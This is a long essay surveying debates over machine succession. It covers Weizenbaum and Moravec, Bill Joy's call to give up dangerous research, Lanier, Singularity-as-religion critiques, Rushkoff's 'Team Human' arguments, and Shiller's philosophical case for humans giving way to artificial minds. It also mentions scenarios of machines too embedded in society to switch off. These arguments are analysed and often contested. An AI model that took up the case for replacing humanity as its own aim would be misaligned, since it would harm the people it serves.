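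In a later conversation with the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen, Weizenbaum discussed Moravec. He thought superior robots lay in the distant future, if they were possible at all, and saw little point in debating them. Pörksen records in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* that Weizenbaum worried about the idea that a person is nothing more than an information-processing machine. He objected to the words "nothing more than" but did not mind scientists comparing the brain to a machine, since all understanding relies on comparisons.

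Weizenbaum had accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity", and Pörksen asked him what a robotics professor had in common with the Nazis. Weizenbaum replied that the Nazis had called Jews vermin to make killing them seem acceptable, and that calling people meat machines could make the end of humanity seem bearable. The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who did not propose killing anyone and wanted to preserve human minds. Many people who believe that the brain is a machine also treat others well. But Moravec did use his theory of what a person is to argue that the disappearance of human bodies would be no great loss, and Weizenbaum objected to that step.

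Weizenbaum also refused to take comfort in the failures of AI. If human dignity depends on what machines cannot do, he said, "the machine becomes the measure of the human being". A computer had already beaten the world chess champion when he said this, and anyone who then chose conversation as the proof of human worth would have had to find another proof since.

### Bill Joy's case for giving up dangerous research

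Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took the forecast much more seriously. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls that he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and left with part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage disturbed him. It described people leaving more and more decisions to machines because the machines made better ones, until society became too complex for people to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". On the next page he found that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning, which describes the kind of displacement that nobody chooses.

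He found support for it in Moravec, who expected robot companies to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Moravec added that governments could tax the robots and keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". Joy then flew to Los Angeles to ask his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, about Kurzweil's plan to merge with machines. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He may have been right, but that wouldn't show the changes were good, since people also get used to bad ones.

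Joy expected that by 2030 engineers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, a doubling every eighteen months. A consumer graphics card of 2025 is about 100,000 times as fast as a good home computer of 2000, almost exactly on his schedule. He also thought a breakthrough in nanotechnology that would allow machines to assemble things atom by atom was quite likely within twenty years, but it has not happened.

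His greatest worry was that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines might all copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a single self-copying device could become millions. Building an atomic bomb had required rare materials and protected information, but he feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge. He considered escape into space, but asked who would be responsible for the people left behind. He also considered defensive shields, such as Drexler's proposed immune system for the planet, but thought that one strong enough to work might attack the living things it was meant to protect.

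That left what Joy called "relinquishment", which meant agreeing not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue some kinds of knowledge. His models were the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 that banned biological and chemical weapons. Inspectors would check that countries and companies complied, and scientists would swear an oath like the one doctors take and report colleagues who broke it.

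The treaties have a mixed record. The Soviet Union cheated on the first. Under the second, inspectors confirmed in 2023 that every declared stock of chemical weapons had been destroyed, though Syria had continued to use such weapons after it joined. Both treaties also banned things that few people wanted to buy, whereas Joy admitted that companies were developing his three technologies for sale. Inspectors would therefore have to look inside private firms and learn their trade secrets, which he thought difficult but possible.

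John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), they accused Joy of "tunnel vision" for following the technology and leaving out the society around it. They thought futurists tended to count "1, 2, 3" and then jump to a million. They recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power station in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had since almost stopped the growth of nuclear power. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable in 1999, but a year later consumers were boycotting it and the seed company Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

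The later history of modified crops partly supports their argument. No company has sold the sterile seeds, and most of Europe grows no modified crops. But farmers elsewhere planted about 44 million hectares of modified crops in 2000 and more than 200 million in 2023. Public pressure changed where the technology was used but did not stop it, and that would not be enough for a self-copying weapon.

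Brown and Duguid were also too confident about what machines could not do. They wrote that robots were unable to learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language or common sense of a five-year-old. They joked that artificial life would be no threat to society until it could join a union or "survive a committee meeting". Language models overturned their claim about language in roughly twenty years, but no robot on sale has a five-year-old's practical sense.

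They thanked Joy for sounding the alarm and suggested that such warnings help to prevent what they predict. One of their examples was Thomas Malthus, who feared in 1798 that population would outrun the food supply. Malthus is a poor example, because fertiliser, better seeds and smaller families did far more to feed people than anyone's response to him. Their general point doesn't count against Joy either. The people behind the protests and treaties that slowed nuclear power thought it might not be controlled without them, and Joy was calling for similar action.

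### Jaron Lanier on people who lower their standards

Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, disagreed with Joy for a different reason. He did not think the machines would work well enough to take over. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its followers hold that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are no more than such patterns, and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. They also think that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and that faster hardware will bring better software. From this they conclude that computers will soon take command of life and matter.

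Lanier rejected the idea that experience is an illusion, arguing that an illusion is itself an experience. Kurzweil agreed in his reply, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, so the objection applies better to philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, with whom Lanier had argued in person. Lanier did not claim to prove that computers could never have experiences. He imagined each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around the beings that deserve moral consideration, and he left computers outside his own circle, partly as a matter of faith.

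Lanier's most original argument concerned Turing's test. If the judge takes the machine for a person, Turing's followers conclude that the machine has become more like a human, but Lanier pointed out that the human might have become less intelligent instead. He thought people outside the laboratory were already making themselves stupid so that software would seem smart. His example was Americans who borrowed money they did not need because the simple programs that rated their credit rewarded borrowing.

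Some evidence suggests that the result of such a test depends on the judge as well as the machine. In the 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges took ELIZA for the human 23 per cent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, a far more capable system. But lowered standards cannot explain all of the machines' results, because a proof in a mathematics competition is right or wrong whatever the examiner feels about the machine that wrote it.

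Lanier expected programs to stay fragile however fast hardware became, a forecast that has held up poorly. He complained that his new laptop, though far faster than the one he had owned ten years earlier, took all night to index its files when the old one had taken an hour. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots. He was right that nobody knew how to write an intelligent program by hand. Researchers avoided that problem by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, which was possible only because of the growth in computing power that he accused his colleagues of fetishising.

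He feared inequality. If software stayed bad, treatments that greatly lengthened life would be expensive, and the very rich might become almost a separate species. He insisted that people would be responsible for whatever happened, and saw no difference between "machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility". This is a useful reply to a company that blames its software. But people can be responsible for things they do not control, as a man is when his dog bites a neighbour.

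### The Singularity as a religion

Lanier called the last of the six beliefs an eschatology, a religious doctrine about the end of the world. Other writers made the same comparison. The novelist Ken MacLeod coined the phrase "the rapture for nerds", a reference to some Christians' belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the Singularity was a religious vision rather than a scientific one. Rushkoff later spoke of a Silicon Valley religion.

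The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that from the ninth century some Christian thinkers began to value the practical arts as a means of recovering the perfection that Adam had lost. He traced this hope from medieval monks through Francis Bacon to the developers of spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. Noble showed that many inventors were devout, but it is harder to show that their devotion explains their inventions, since nearly everyone in Europe was Christian for most of that time.

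For *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied popular science books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others, did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, and talked to users of the online world Second Life. He found that the books follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which believers trapped in a bad world expect to move soon to a perfect one. He also argued that these promises help win prestige and money for research.

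Meghan O'Gieblyn grew up as an evangelical Christian, studied at a Bible college and lost her faith. Some years later she became absorbed in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021) she describes recognising in it the promises she had given up. Even the arguments about uploading had precedents in Christian theology. The third-century theologian Origen compared the body to a river, because its matter is always changing, and held that its form is what rises from the dead. Kurzweil has compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. O'Gieblyn is only one reader, but her case shows that the likeness scholars notice between the two sets of beliefs can also attract someone to Kurzweil's ideas.

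These writers describe four main features that the two kinds of story share.

| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Writing about the Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| A corrupt present | A world of sin and death | Slow, forgetful brains in bodies that wear out |
| An imminent break | The end of the age, expected soon | The Singularity, expected within decades |
| New bodies | The dead rise in bodies that cannot decay | Minds move into computers or robots |
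| A saved community | The faithful | People who merge or upload |

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies the comparison to people who fear AI as well as those who welcome it. He describes a story in six stages: a bad present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the suffering, a machine with the wrong goals is the threat, and the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to give the machine the right goals. Thelot expects the people saved to be those who can afford the technology.

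### Whether the likeness counts against the forecast

Thelot concludes from these similarities that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" than as an expression of old anxieties. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, said that all the talk of artificial general intelligence is about creating God, and that he doesn't believe in it because he is a firm atheist, according to Dnes.bg's *Създателите на ИИ се ужасяват от това, че се превръщат в Бог*.

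The Singularity's resemblance to religion does not show that the forecast is false, because whether engineers can build a machine that matches people at every mental task does not depend on what the idea reminds people of. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like the Book of Genesis, but later evidence supported Lemaître. In a similar defence, Kurzweil accepts that his forecast has something in common with religious hopes, but says he began studying trends in technology to time his own inventions.

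Thelot makes a stronger argument by listing more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, none of which has proved correct. So many failures are a good reason to be suspicious of the next prediction. However, most of the failed prophets relied on scripture or revelation, so we can learn little from their failures about forecasts based on other evidence. The record would also contain only failures even if the danger were real, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction.

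Thelot's six stages are broad enough to fit a warning that everyone would want a government to heed. If astronomers discovered an asteroid on course for Earth, they would announce it, people would panic, humanity's survival would be at stake, and engineers might deflect it at the last moment. Thelot uses a diverted asteroid as an example of the rescue stage. The pattern is also a poor fit for the worst AI forecasts, in which a machine kills everyone, including the faithful, and leaves no saved community or utopia.

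The comparison with religion can still affect how much weight to give believers' predictions, because their confidence is poor evidence if they are predicting what they long for. One suspicion is that forecasters expect the Singularity just in time to save them from dying. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 forecasts of human-level AI and did not find it. They did find that more than a third of the forecasters expected such a machine 15 to 25 years after they were writing, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far away for anyone to check for a long time.

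The comparison is also hard to test as a psychological theory. *Why the ideology of AI looks so much like religion* (2026), in the Catholic magazine Aleteia, draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor to argue that modern people have lost their religious traditions but not the longing behind them, which they now direct at AI. Its best example is Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who in 2017 registered a church, since closed, to develop and worship an AI "Godhead". A writer who knows the industry disagrees in The Free Press' *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, reporting that AI researchers joke about "building God" but are mostly contented materialists, and that their work leads them to religious questions they were not asking before. Other AI workers are already religious. Dnes.bg describes a Google DeepMind researcher who holds a monthly prayer lunch at the office. If one person's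 prayers and another's lack of interest in prayer both count as signs of a longing for God, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

The comparison with religion is most useful for explaining why people welcome the Singularity, rather than why they expect it. Moravec and Kurzweil relied on the idea that evolution has a direction and that its next stage is higher than this one, because growth in computing power alone gives no reason to rejoice at being replaced. Teilhard had argued for a similar view of evolution as a Christian, and Huxley as an atheist. A reader who recognizes this idea can accept the forecast and still ask why the next stage should be better.

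Some supporters of AI now openly seek a religious defence of it. Will Manidis, a Christian entrepreneur, wants the industry to explain why innovation is a "moral imperative". He told Mother Jones (*Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI*, 2026) that the industry's leaders had failed to offer "a coherent apologetic", the term for a reasoned defence of a faith.

The religion scholar Liz Bucar draws a more practical conclusion than Thelot. In *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026), she argues that technology leaders' beliefs about the future are shaping how AI is developed in private. Her claim could be true even if the forecast is wrong. An executive who expects machines to end disease and poverty within ten years has a reason to regard the harm his company does in the meantime as minor by comparison. Outsiders could look for signs of this influence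 in what companies build, what they spend on safety and which laws they oppose, without first settling when the Singularity will come.

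## Douglas Rushkoff's case against passing the torch, 2013 to 2022

Douglas Rushkoff was an early enthusiast for digital culture. In the early 1990s he wrote *Cyberia*, a book about the internet's West Coast subcultures. He recalls that his publisher cancelled it in 1993 because it expected the internet to be over before the book came out. A different publisher released it in 1994, according to Bell and Chaplin's *Douglas Rushkoff on Being the Intellectual Dominatrix of Billionaire Tech Bros* (2025). Rushkoff now teaches media theory at the City University of New York. Since 2013 he has argued in books, talks and a podcast that people should refuse to make way for machines.

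### The exchange on the panel

In a video for Big Think, Rushkoff describes a panel discussion with "a famous transhumanist". The man argued that people would have to pass the torch of evolution to their digital successors. Once computers could really think, people should stay only as long as the machines needed them to keep the lights on and oil their circuits, and then "fade into oblivion". Rushkoff objected that humans are special because they are weird, quirky and ambiguous, and that they deserve a place in the digital future. The man replied, "Oh, Rushkoff, you're just saying that because you're human." Rushkoff accepted the description and said he was on "Team Human", which became the name of his podcast and of his 2019 book.

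Rushkoff repeats the retort in nearly the same words each time, but the description of the man changes. Early in 2019 he told Knowledge at Wharton that the man was "one of the singularity guys", who had added that climate change doesn't really matter because we won't need the climate much longer. The co-host of an event in Palo Alto, writing for Shareable, remembered hearing about a "technologist". At Civic Hall in New York, Rushkoff refused to name the man, and the reporter in MediaPost's *Douglas Rushkoff* presumed he meant Ray Kurzweil. In *Team Human*, a talk at the Techonomy conference, Rushkoff attributed the reply to "a singularity person like Kurzweil", using the present tense as if he often heard it.

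None of these versions gives a date or place for the exchange. In August 2015 Rushkoff hosted a panel with the philosopher Steve Fuller and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, both sympathetic to transhumanism, but there is no good reason to assume the exchange happened there. He later shared the panel as Team Human's *IBM Watson "If I Only Had A Brain"*.

Kurzweil seems unlikely to have been the speaker. In the Techonomy talk, Rushkoff quotes the speaker as saying that "the future for humanity is extinction", but Kurzweil promises in his books that people will merge with machines and that civilisation will remain human. The speech sounds much more like Moravec. An unnamed speaker on an undated panel is weak evidence that many people hold this view, though his identity doesn't affect whether he was right.

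The transhumanist's retort is a poor argument. A patient has a motive for saying that his life is worth saving, but he may still be right. And if being human disqualifies someone from judging the matter, the transhumanist was disqualified too. Philosophers make a more careful version of the complaint, the charge of speciesism. Rushkoff's usual reply, "guilty as charged", gets a laugh, but it turns a question about value into one about loyalty, and a machine could be just as loyal to its own side. He makes a better point in the Big Think video, where he says that we shouldn't get rid of ourselves until we understand what we are. Nobody could reverse human extinction, so even someone with no loyalty to the species has reason to be cautious.

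### Usefulness as the measure of a person

Rushkoff first took on the Singularity at length in *Present Shock* (2013), where he argues that digital media keep people in a perpetual present, without the stories that used to give them a sense of direction. According to a review, The Rumpus' *Present Shock* (2013), the last chapter, "Apocalypto", is about the longing for an ending and likens the Singularity movement to a religion. He later gave a commercial explanation for this longing in an interview, Hendrix's *Douglas Rushkoff on the Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires* (2022). He said that investors plan an "exit strategy" for every company and come to think that civilisation needs one too. This might explain why some people find the forecast of a Singularity attractive, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is correct.

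By the time he launched his podcast, Rushkoff had an argument about value as well. Rushkoff (2016), in *Team Human*, wrote that if we understand people as the market does, in terms of their "utility value", then "all is surely lost before we've even begun". Set out in steps, with the fourth taken from his later interviews, the argument runs like this:

1. The market values people for their usefulness.
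2. Machines will always be more useful than people.
3. So by the market's measure, people are obsolete.
4. People have a worth that does not depend on their usefulness.
5. So the market's measure is the wrong one for people.

The argument depends on its fourth step, because someone who denies it can accept the first three and conclude that people are obsolete. Rushkoff gave his best defence of it in Gaslit Nation's *The Douglas Rushkoff Interview* (2023). He recalled the children's television presenter Fred Rogers, who told his viewers that he liked them just the way they were, before they could add or read. He also mentioned the Sabbath, a day on which people produce nothing and are still sacred. These examples don't prove the step, but most people already accept it, since few would say that a newborn baby has less claim to live because a machine does more work.

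At other times Rushkoff defends human worth by listing human talents. People can "sustain paradox over time", he told the Techonomy audience, and can enjoy a David Lynch film without understanding it. This undermines the argument from Fred Rogers. If people matter because they are good at ambiguity, a machine equally good at it would matter as much, and a literal-minded person would matter less. Weizenbaum had warned against basing human dignity on whatever machines can't yet do, and the ability to enjoy a David Lynch film is no safer a basis than the ability to play chess was.

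The second step also has a weakness that supports Rushkoff's case. A thing is useful only to someone who wants something. If people disappeared, a dishwasher would no longer be useful, and a superintelligence would be useful only if it had purposes of its own. So usefulness to people can't be a reason to replace them all. Rushkoff comes close to this point when he calls technologies "mechanisms we've constructed to make our lives better".

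But people who want machines to replace humans needn't care about usefulness. Moravec wanted culture to continue, and Rushkoff describes technologists who see humanity as a temporary stage in information's progress towards greater complexity. To answer them, he would have to show that more complex beings are not worth more, and he has said much less about this than about markets. He calls their view a "perverted understanding of evolution", and told Knowledge at Wharton that Darwin wrote about collaboration and not about individuals competing to survive, though Darwin wrote about both. Even if Rushkoff were right about Darwin, an account of how species arise would not settle whether humans should give way to machines.

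### Why a growing company wants fewer people

Rushkoff's second thesis is that contempt for human beings suits an economy that has to grow. In his TED talk *How to be "Team Human" in the Digital Future*, he said that human beings want health care, money and meaning, so businesses plan to get rid of them. "You can't scale with people," he said. In his strategy+business article *Team Human vs Team AI*, he writes that much of the commentary from Wall Street and Silicon Valley treats humans as "another externality", a cost for somebody else to bear. Every rise in the minimum wage makes people more expensive to employ.

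At Techonomy, Rushkoff argued that production needs land, labour and capital, but only capital can grow exponentially, so an economy built on growth rewards capital and neglects the other two. He traced the demand for growth to medieval kings, who banned local currencies and made people borrow the royal one at interest. Since borrowers had to pay back more than they had received, the economy had to expand. When Europeans ran out of colonies to take, he said, companies began to colonise human attention instead.

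Interest doesn't require growth in the way he describes. If a king lends out the only 100 coins in a country and wants 105 back, the borrowers can still repay him in full. They can pay him five coins first, earn those back when he spends them on bread, and then repay the 100. Interest creates a shortage of coins only if the lender hoards what he collects.

Rushkoff's examples are also unreliable. He said at Techonomy that Wall Street called Twitter a failure when Twitter was making $2 billion a year in profit. Twitter's revenue passed $2 billion in 2015, but the company lost about half a billion dollars that year and made no annual profit until 2018. In *Money is a Forever Chemical, AI is Forever Slop* (2026), Rushkoff writes that Philip the Fair of France sent the Knights Templar to kill people who used other money, but Philip is better known for arresting the Templars and having dozens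 of them burned.

The claim about modern companies does not depend on the medieval history. Venture capitalists expect the firms they back to grow very fast, and a firm that can serve a million more customers without hiring anyone will please them. David Kirkpatrick, who ran the conference, asked how anyone could oppose growth in Guatemala or Honduras. Rushkoff replied that he would gladly help poor countries grow, but most of the companies in the room were doing something else.

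It is less clear that any of this involves contempt. World of Weird Things' *why tech companies aren’t building our new machine overlords* (2019) objects that Rushkoff mistakes indifference for ideology. It argues that executives who automate jobs don't think humans are the problem and "just don't care." The blog regards transhumanists, by contrast, as "Team Human Plus", because they want technology to make people more capable. Rushkoff's own economics supports the objection about executives. If the demand for growth pushes companies to cut workers, they will do it whether or not anyone in charge despises people, and talking executives out of a philosophy they may not hold would save few jobs.

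### Inevitability as somebody's choice

Rushkoff's third thesis is that people make the future, so anyone who calls an outcome inevitable is hiding a decision. In *Team Human* he writes that intervening in the machine is "simply a refusal to accept any particular outcome as inevitable", according to *'Team Human' Stresses That The Future Lies In Connection And Cooperation*, an NPR review published by Michigan Public. In his essay *Survival of the Richest*, which he expanded into the 2022 book, he writes that the digital future seemed open in the early 1990s. Then investors arrived, and it became "a predestined scenario we bet on with our venture capital but arrive at passively". He thinks this relieved everyone of responsibility for the outcome.

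Rushkoff is right that forecasters often leave out the decisions people make. A company that says AI will inevitably replace its call centre is leaving out its own decision to buy the AI. But his thesis doesn't fully answer Vinge's argument about competition. If a rival's automated call centre costs a tenth as much, a manager who refuses to automate may put her company out of business. She would have a real choice only if a rule bound both companies.

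Rushkoff has at least one such rule in mind. He told Gaslit Nation that he would swap the tax rates on capital gains with those on wages and dividends. Work would then be taxed at the lower rate, and shareholders would have more reason to want steady dividends than a rising share price. But he also said that the richest people more or less own the government, and that those competing to shape AI regulation "don't really value human beings". This leaves him relying mainly on solidarity between people who meet face to face. *Team Human* ends with the words "find the others", a phrase he took from the psychedelics campaigner Timothy Leary. Friendship may well make people less willing to regard each other as obsolete, but it is hard to see how it would stop the manager with the cheaper rival.

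His recent writing fits awkwardly with the thesis. In his essay "Embracing Apocalypse" (1 September 2026), he describes sitting for days beside a dying relative and finding that he could help only once he stopped trying to change anything. He asks whether surrender might be "our last best hope" in a world in crisis, and says that he has turned from an agent of change into an agent of care. He means accepting collapse and grief, not machines as heirs. Still, a reader of *Team Human* could ask him who decided that the collapse was inevitable.

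### The Esalen story

Rushkoff also has a theory about where Silicon Valley got the idea of a machine successor, which he published in *The Russians aren’t coming to Silicon Valley, they’re already here* (2017) and again in *The Anti-Human Religion of Silicon Valley* (2018). In the 1980s, he writes, the Esalen Institute at Big Sur in California invited Soviet scientists and spiritualists to meet Americans in the hope of preventing nuclear war. Some of the visitors were Cosmists, heirs to the Russian movement that hoped to conquer death and settle space. In meetings and hot tubs, they talked about reassembling the dead atom by atom and moving minds into robots. Their listeners included people who would later build and fund the big technology firms. Rushkoff says he has not seen the story documented elsewhere and pieced it together from interviews with people involved. In 2017 he named two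 of them: Robert Schwartz, whom he calls an Apple entrepreneur, and Willis Harman of the Stanford Research Institute.

Much of the setting is well documented. Esalen's co-founder Michael Murphy had tried to communicate by telepathy with a Russian psychic, and went to the Soviet Union in 1971. When the United States boycotted the 1980 Moscow Olympics, Esalen responded by starting a Soviet-American exchange programme that Laurance Rockefeller initially paid for, according to Carnegie Corporation's *War Games*. Its first director, Jim Hickman, was a parapsychologist who had travelled through Central Asia meeting shamans, according to The Russia Program's *Jim Hickman*. Esalen confirms that the meetings often moved to the hot tubs, and Newsweek mentioned the tubs in its 1983 headline, *Esalen's Hot-Tub Diplomacy*.

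In 1982 Hickman and the former astronaut Rusty Schweickart met Soviet officials to discuss a "spacebridge", a live video link between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Radiotopia's *Spacebridge Timeline*. The first one, that September, connected Moscow with a rock festival staged by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, though the satellite carried mostly music.

Accounts of the exchange show different interests from those in Rushkoff's story. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times traced the programme to Soviet research on the unconscious mind and "hidden human reserves". An earlier Los Angeles Times report, *The Future for Esalen*, listed holistic health, herbal medicine, parapsychology, book exchanges and visits by writers. Track Two's *Our History*, the programme's own record, describes how the Murphys introduced Norman Mailer to the Soviet Writers' Union. Track Two later took up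 ethnic conflict and sports coaching. Jeffrey Kripal's 2007 history of Esalen also gives psychics a large part. People who believe in hidden human powers want to develop their bodies and minds, which is nearly the opposite of leaving both behind for a computer.

Rushkoff does not name a particular meeting, a Soviet Cosmist who attended, or anyone in Silicon Valley who says they got the idea there. Harman died in 1997, so that conversation was at least about twenty years old when Rushkoff published the claim. Rushkoff's account of the doctrine is also doubtful. He describes the Cosmists as gnostics who regarded the body as the source of sin, but Fedorov, their founder, wanted to physically resurrect everyone who had died.

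The timing does make his story more plausible. The historian Michael Hagemeister dates the label "Russian Cosmism" to the 1970s, when Soviet intellectuals began to group these thinkers into a school. A Moscow publisher reissued Fedorov's work in 1982, so a Soviet visitor of that period might well have talked about him in a hot tub.

The Americans didn't need the Soviet visitor to give them these ideas. Bernal had imagined brains housed in cylinders in 1929. The French engineer Jean Coutrot was using the word "transhumanism" in the 1930s, according to *Mind Machine*, and Julian Huxley spread it in English. Good had described the intelligence explosion by 1965. Moravec, at Stanford, had proposed both robot heirs and the transfer of minds into machines in 1976, four years before Esalen began its exchange. Soviet visitors may have encouraged some Californians in ideas they already had, but Rushkoff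 has not shown that the ideas came from the visitors. Other writers use the name "cosmist" more loosely. In *Enchanted Biopolitics*, Genovese calls today's space-minded billionaires "American cosmists" and cites Rushkoff for their escape plans, but this is a comparison and doesn't depend on a meeting at Big Sur.

### Five men in the desert

Rushkoff warns of "a league of tech billionaires" who have learned to see people as the problem. His most famous evidence is a 2017 meeting at a desert resort, where he expected to give a speech. Instead, five rich men sat down with him and asked whether Alaska or New Zealand would suffer less from climate change. One had nearly finished an underground bunker and wanted to know how to control his guards once money was worthless. The men considered putting combination locks on the food supply and making the guards wear disciplinary collars. Rushkoff advised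 them to treat the guards very well now. The obvious objection to his argument is that he mistakes the views of a few people for those of an industry.

This story has changed too. In the 2018 essay, the five men came from "the upper echelon of the hedge fund world" and Rushkoff had expected to address investment bankers. In the TED talk, they were "tech billionaires" and he had expected tech executives. In 2022 he told Hendrix that two were definitely billionaires and the others probably close. When he announced the book that year in *Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires*, Rushkoff (2022) concluded that "the tech elite mean to leave us all behind".

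The beliefs of five financiers aren't evidence of what engineers believe. A man who builds a bunker also wants very much to survive, so he is a strange example of someone ready to disappear. The bunker owner and the transhumanist on the panel are both willing to write off most other people. That is a serious charge, but it is different from the charge that they want machines to replace humanity.

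Rushkoff answers that he is criticising a way of thinking, which he calls "The Mindset", more than particular people. When Hendrix asked him to define it, he said it was the Silicon Valley belief that humans are the problem and technology the solution, and that the wealthy can outrun the damage their businesses do. He added several other features, including a faith that science leaves no room for a soul, a view of human relationships as markets, and a fear of women and nature. Criticising a mindset is fairer to individuals, but it makes the charge harder to test. An executive could have most of these attitudes and still be horrified by human extinction, and Rushkoff gives no way of telling how many executives hold all of them.

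The transhumanist philosopher John Messerly (2018), in *Survival of the Richest*, agreed with Rushkoff that many powerful people would willingly abandon or enslave the rest, but pointed out that cruelty and genocide are much older than computers. He blamed "apelike brains" prone to aggression and superstition, which he thought were lethal when combined with modern technology. He concluded that people should probably change their moral and intellectual natures to survive.

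Rushkoff gave a partial answer in the Big Think video, where he argued that people do their worst when they stop seeing others as human, as slave owners did. That describes many atrocities well, but unlike Messerly's account, it doesn't explain why people dehumanise each other so readily. Messerly's remedy also has a problem, because the people who would design the improved human nature and decide who gets it would still have the same flaws.

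### What Rushkoff thinks machines can do

Rushkoff has consistently played down AI. In 2017 he compared the excitement over IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to seeing the Virgin Mary in a tortilla. At Techonomy he called AI "a fixed game", like the final opponent in a video game, which beats you because somebody programmed it to. He thought a machine that passed Turing's test would only show how dumb people had become. Lanier made the same point. Rushkoff also said that only computer scientists claim to understand the brain, and that neuroscientists admit they don't.

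Rushkoff's remark about the brain is a good reason to distrust promises of uploading, which would require copying one, but not to doubt that machines can become capable, since engineers built language models with little help from neuroscience. His comparison with a fixed game suited chess and quiz shows better than it suits later systems. Nobody rigged the problems of the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad so that a computer would win. A defender could rightly say that mathematics is still a closed world with clear rules, unlike a stranger's kitchen, but that is a much smaller claim than Rushkoff's.

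He has not revised his view much. In July 2024 he still saw generative AI as only the latest in a long line of communication technologies, according to Machines Like Us' *Douglas Rushkoff Doesn't Want to Talk About AI* (2024). In his September 2026 essay on money, he writes that AI became the new space race "even without a demonstrated function", and that its main purpose is to keep Nvidia's chips in production after the market for digital art tokens crashed. He notes that AI companies, like cryptocurrencies, deal in "tokens", but a crypto token is something people own and trade, while a token in a language model is a fragment of text that the company counts to bill its customers. Chip makers do profit from both industries, but AI has a demonstrated function, since people use it to write working software.

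These doubts are in tension with his 2016 argument, which began by granting that machines will always be more useful than people. If AI has no function, the market has no reason to prefer it, and the threat he described goes away. His claim that people matter for reasons other than usefulness becomes more important if AI is as useful as he first assumed, and it would still hold if a machine could do everything.

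## Machine succession defended as a good, 2013 to 2026

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk quarrelled about AI at a party in California's Napa Valley. Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and when Musk disagreed, Page accused him of speciesism. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) dates the accusation to 2015, while Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk puts the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013. Page does not seem to have published his own account, so the story comes from Musk and other guests. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page saw digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution.

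Rushkoff's transhumanist made much the same complaint. Neither he nor Page is on record with a full argument for it, but others have made several.

### Shiller's case for replacement

The most careful defence comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which the journal *Bioethics* published in 2017. He argued that people should bring about their own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources. He relied on four premises:

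1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. The same land, energy and materials would produce more well-being in these creatures than in humans.
4. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.

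Shiller defended the fourth premise by comparing it with a rule that most people accept, that we should not make future generations much worse off for a small gain of our own. Heating the climate for profit breaks that rule. But a large policy changes who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. The people who suffer in a hotter world might never have been born without the policy that heated it, so it is hard to say that the policy harmed them. Shiller concluded that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, he saw no good reason to forbid people from lowering future well-being without also recommending that they raise it.

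He said nobody should force extinction on people who don't want it, commit suicide, or lose the right to have children. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have artificial companions. He left open whether people have a duty to do this, and claimed only that it would be "the good and decent thing".

Shiller also answered three objections. The first was that struggle makes a life better. He replied that designers could give their creatures the right amount of struggle, that humans are unlikely to have hit on that amount by luck, and that we don't teach our children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate solvency later. The second was that we could perfect humans instead. He replied that evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, and that perfect humans would still need farmland. The third was that humanity is valuable for the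 diversity it adds. He replied that designers could create more varied beings, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. This concession matters more than he suggests, because a proposal that lets some humans survive is a case for a much smaller population rather than for extinction.

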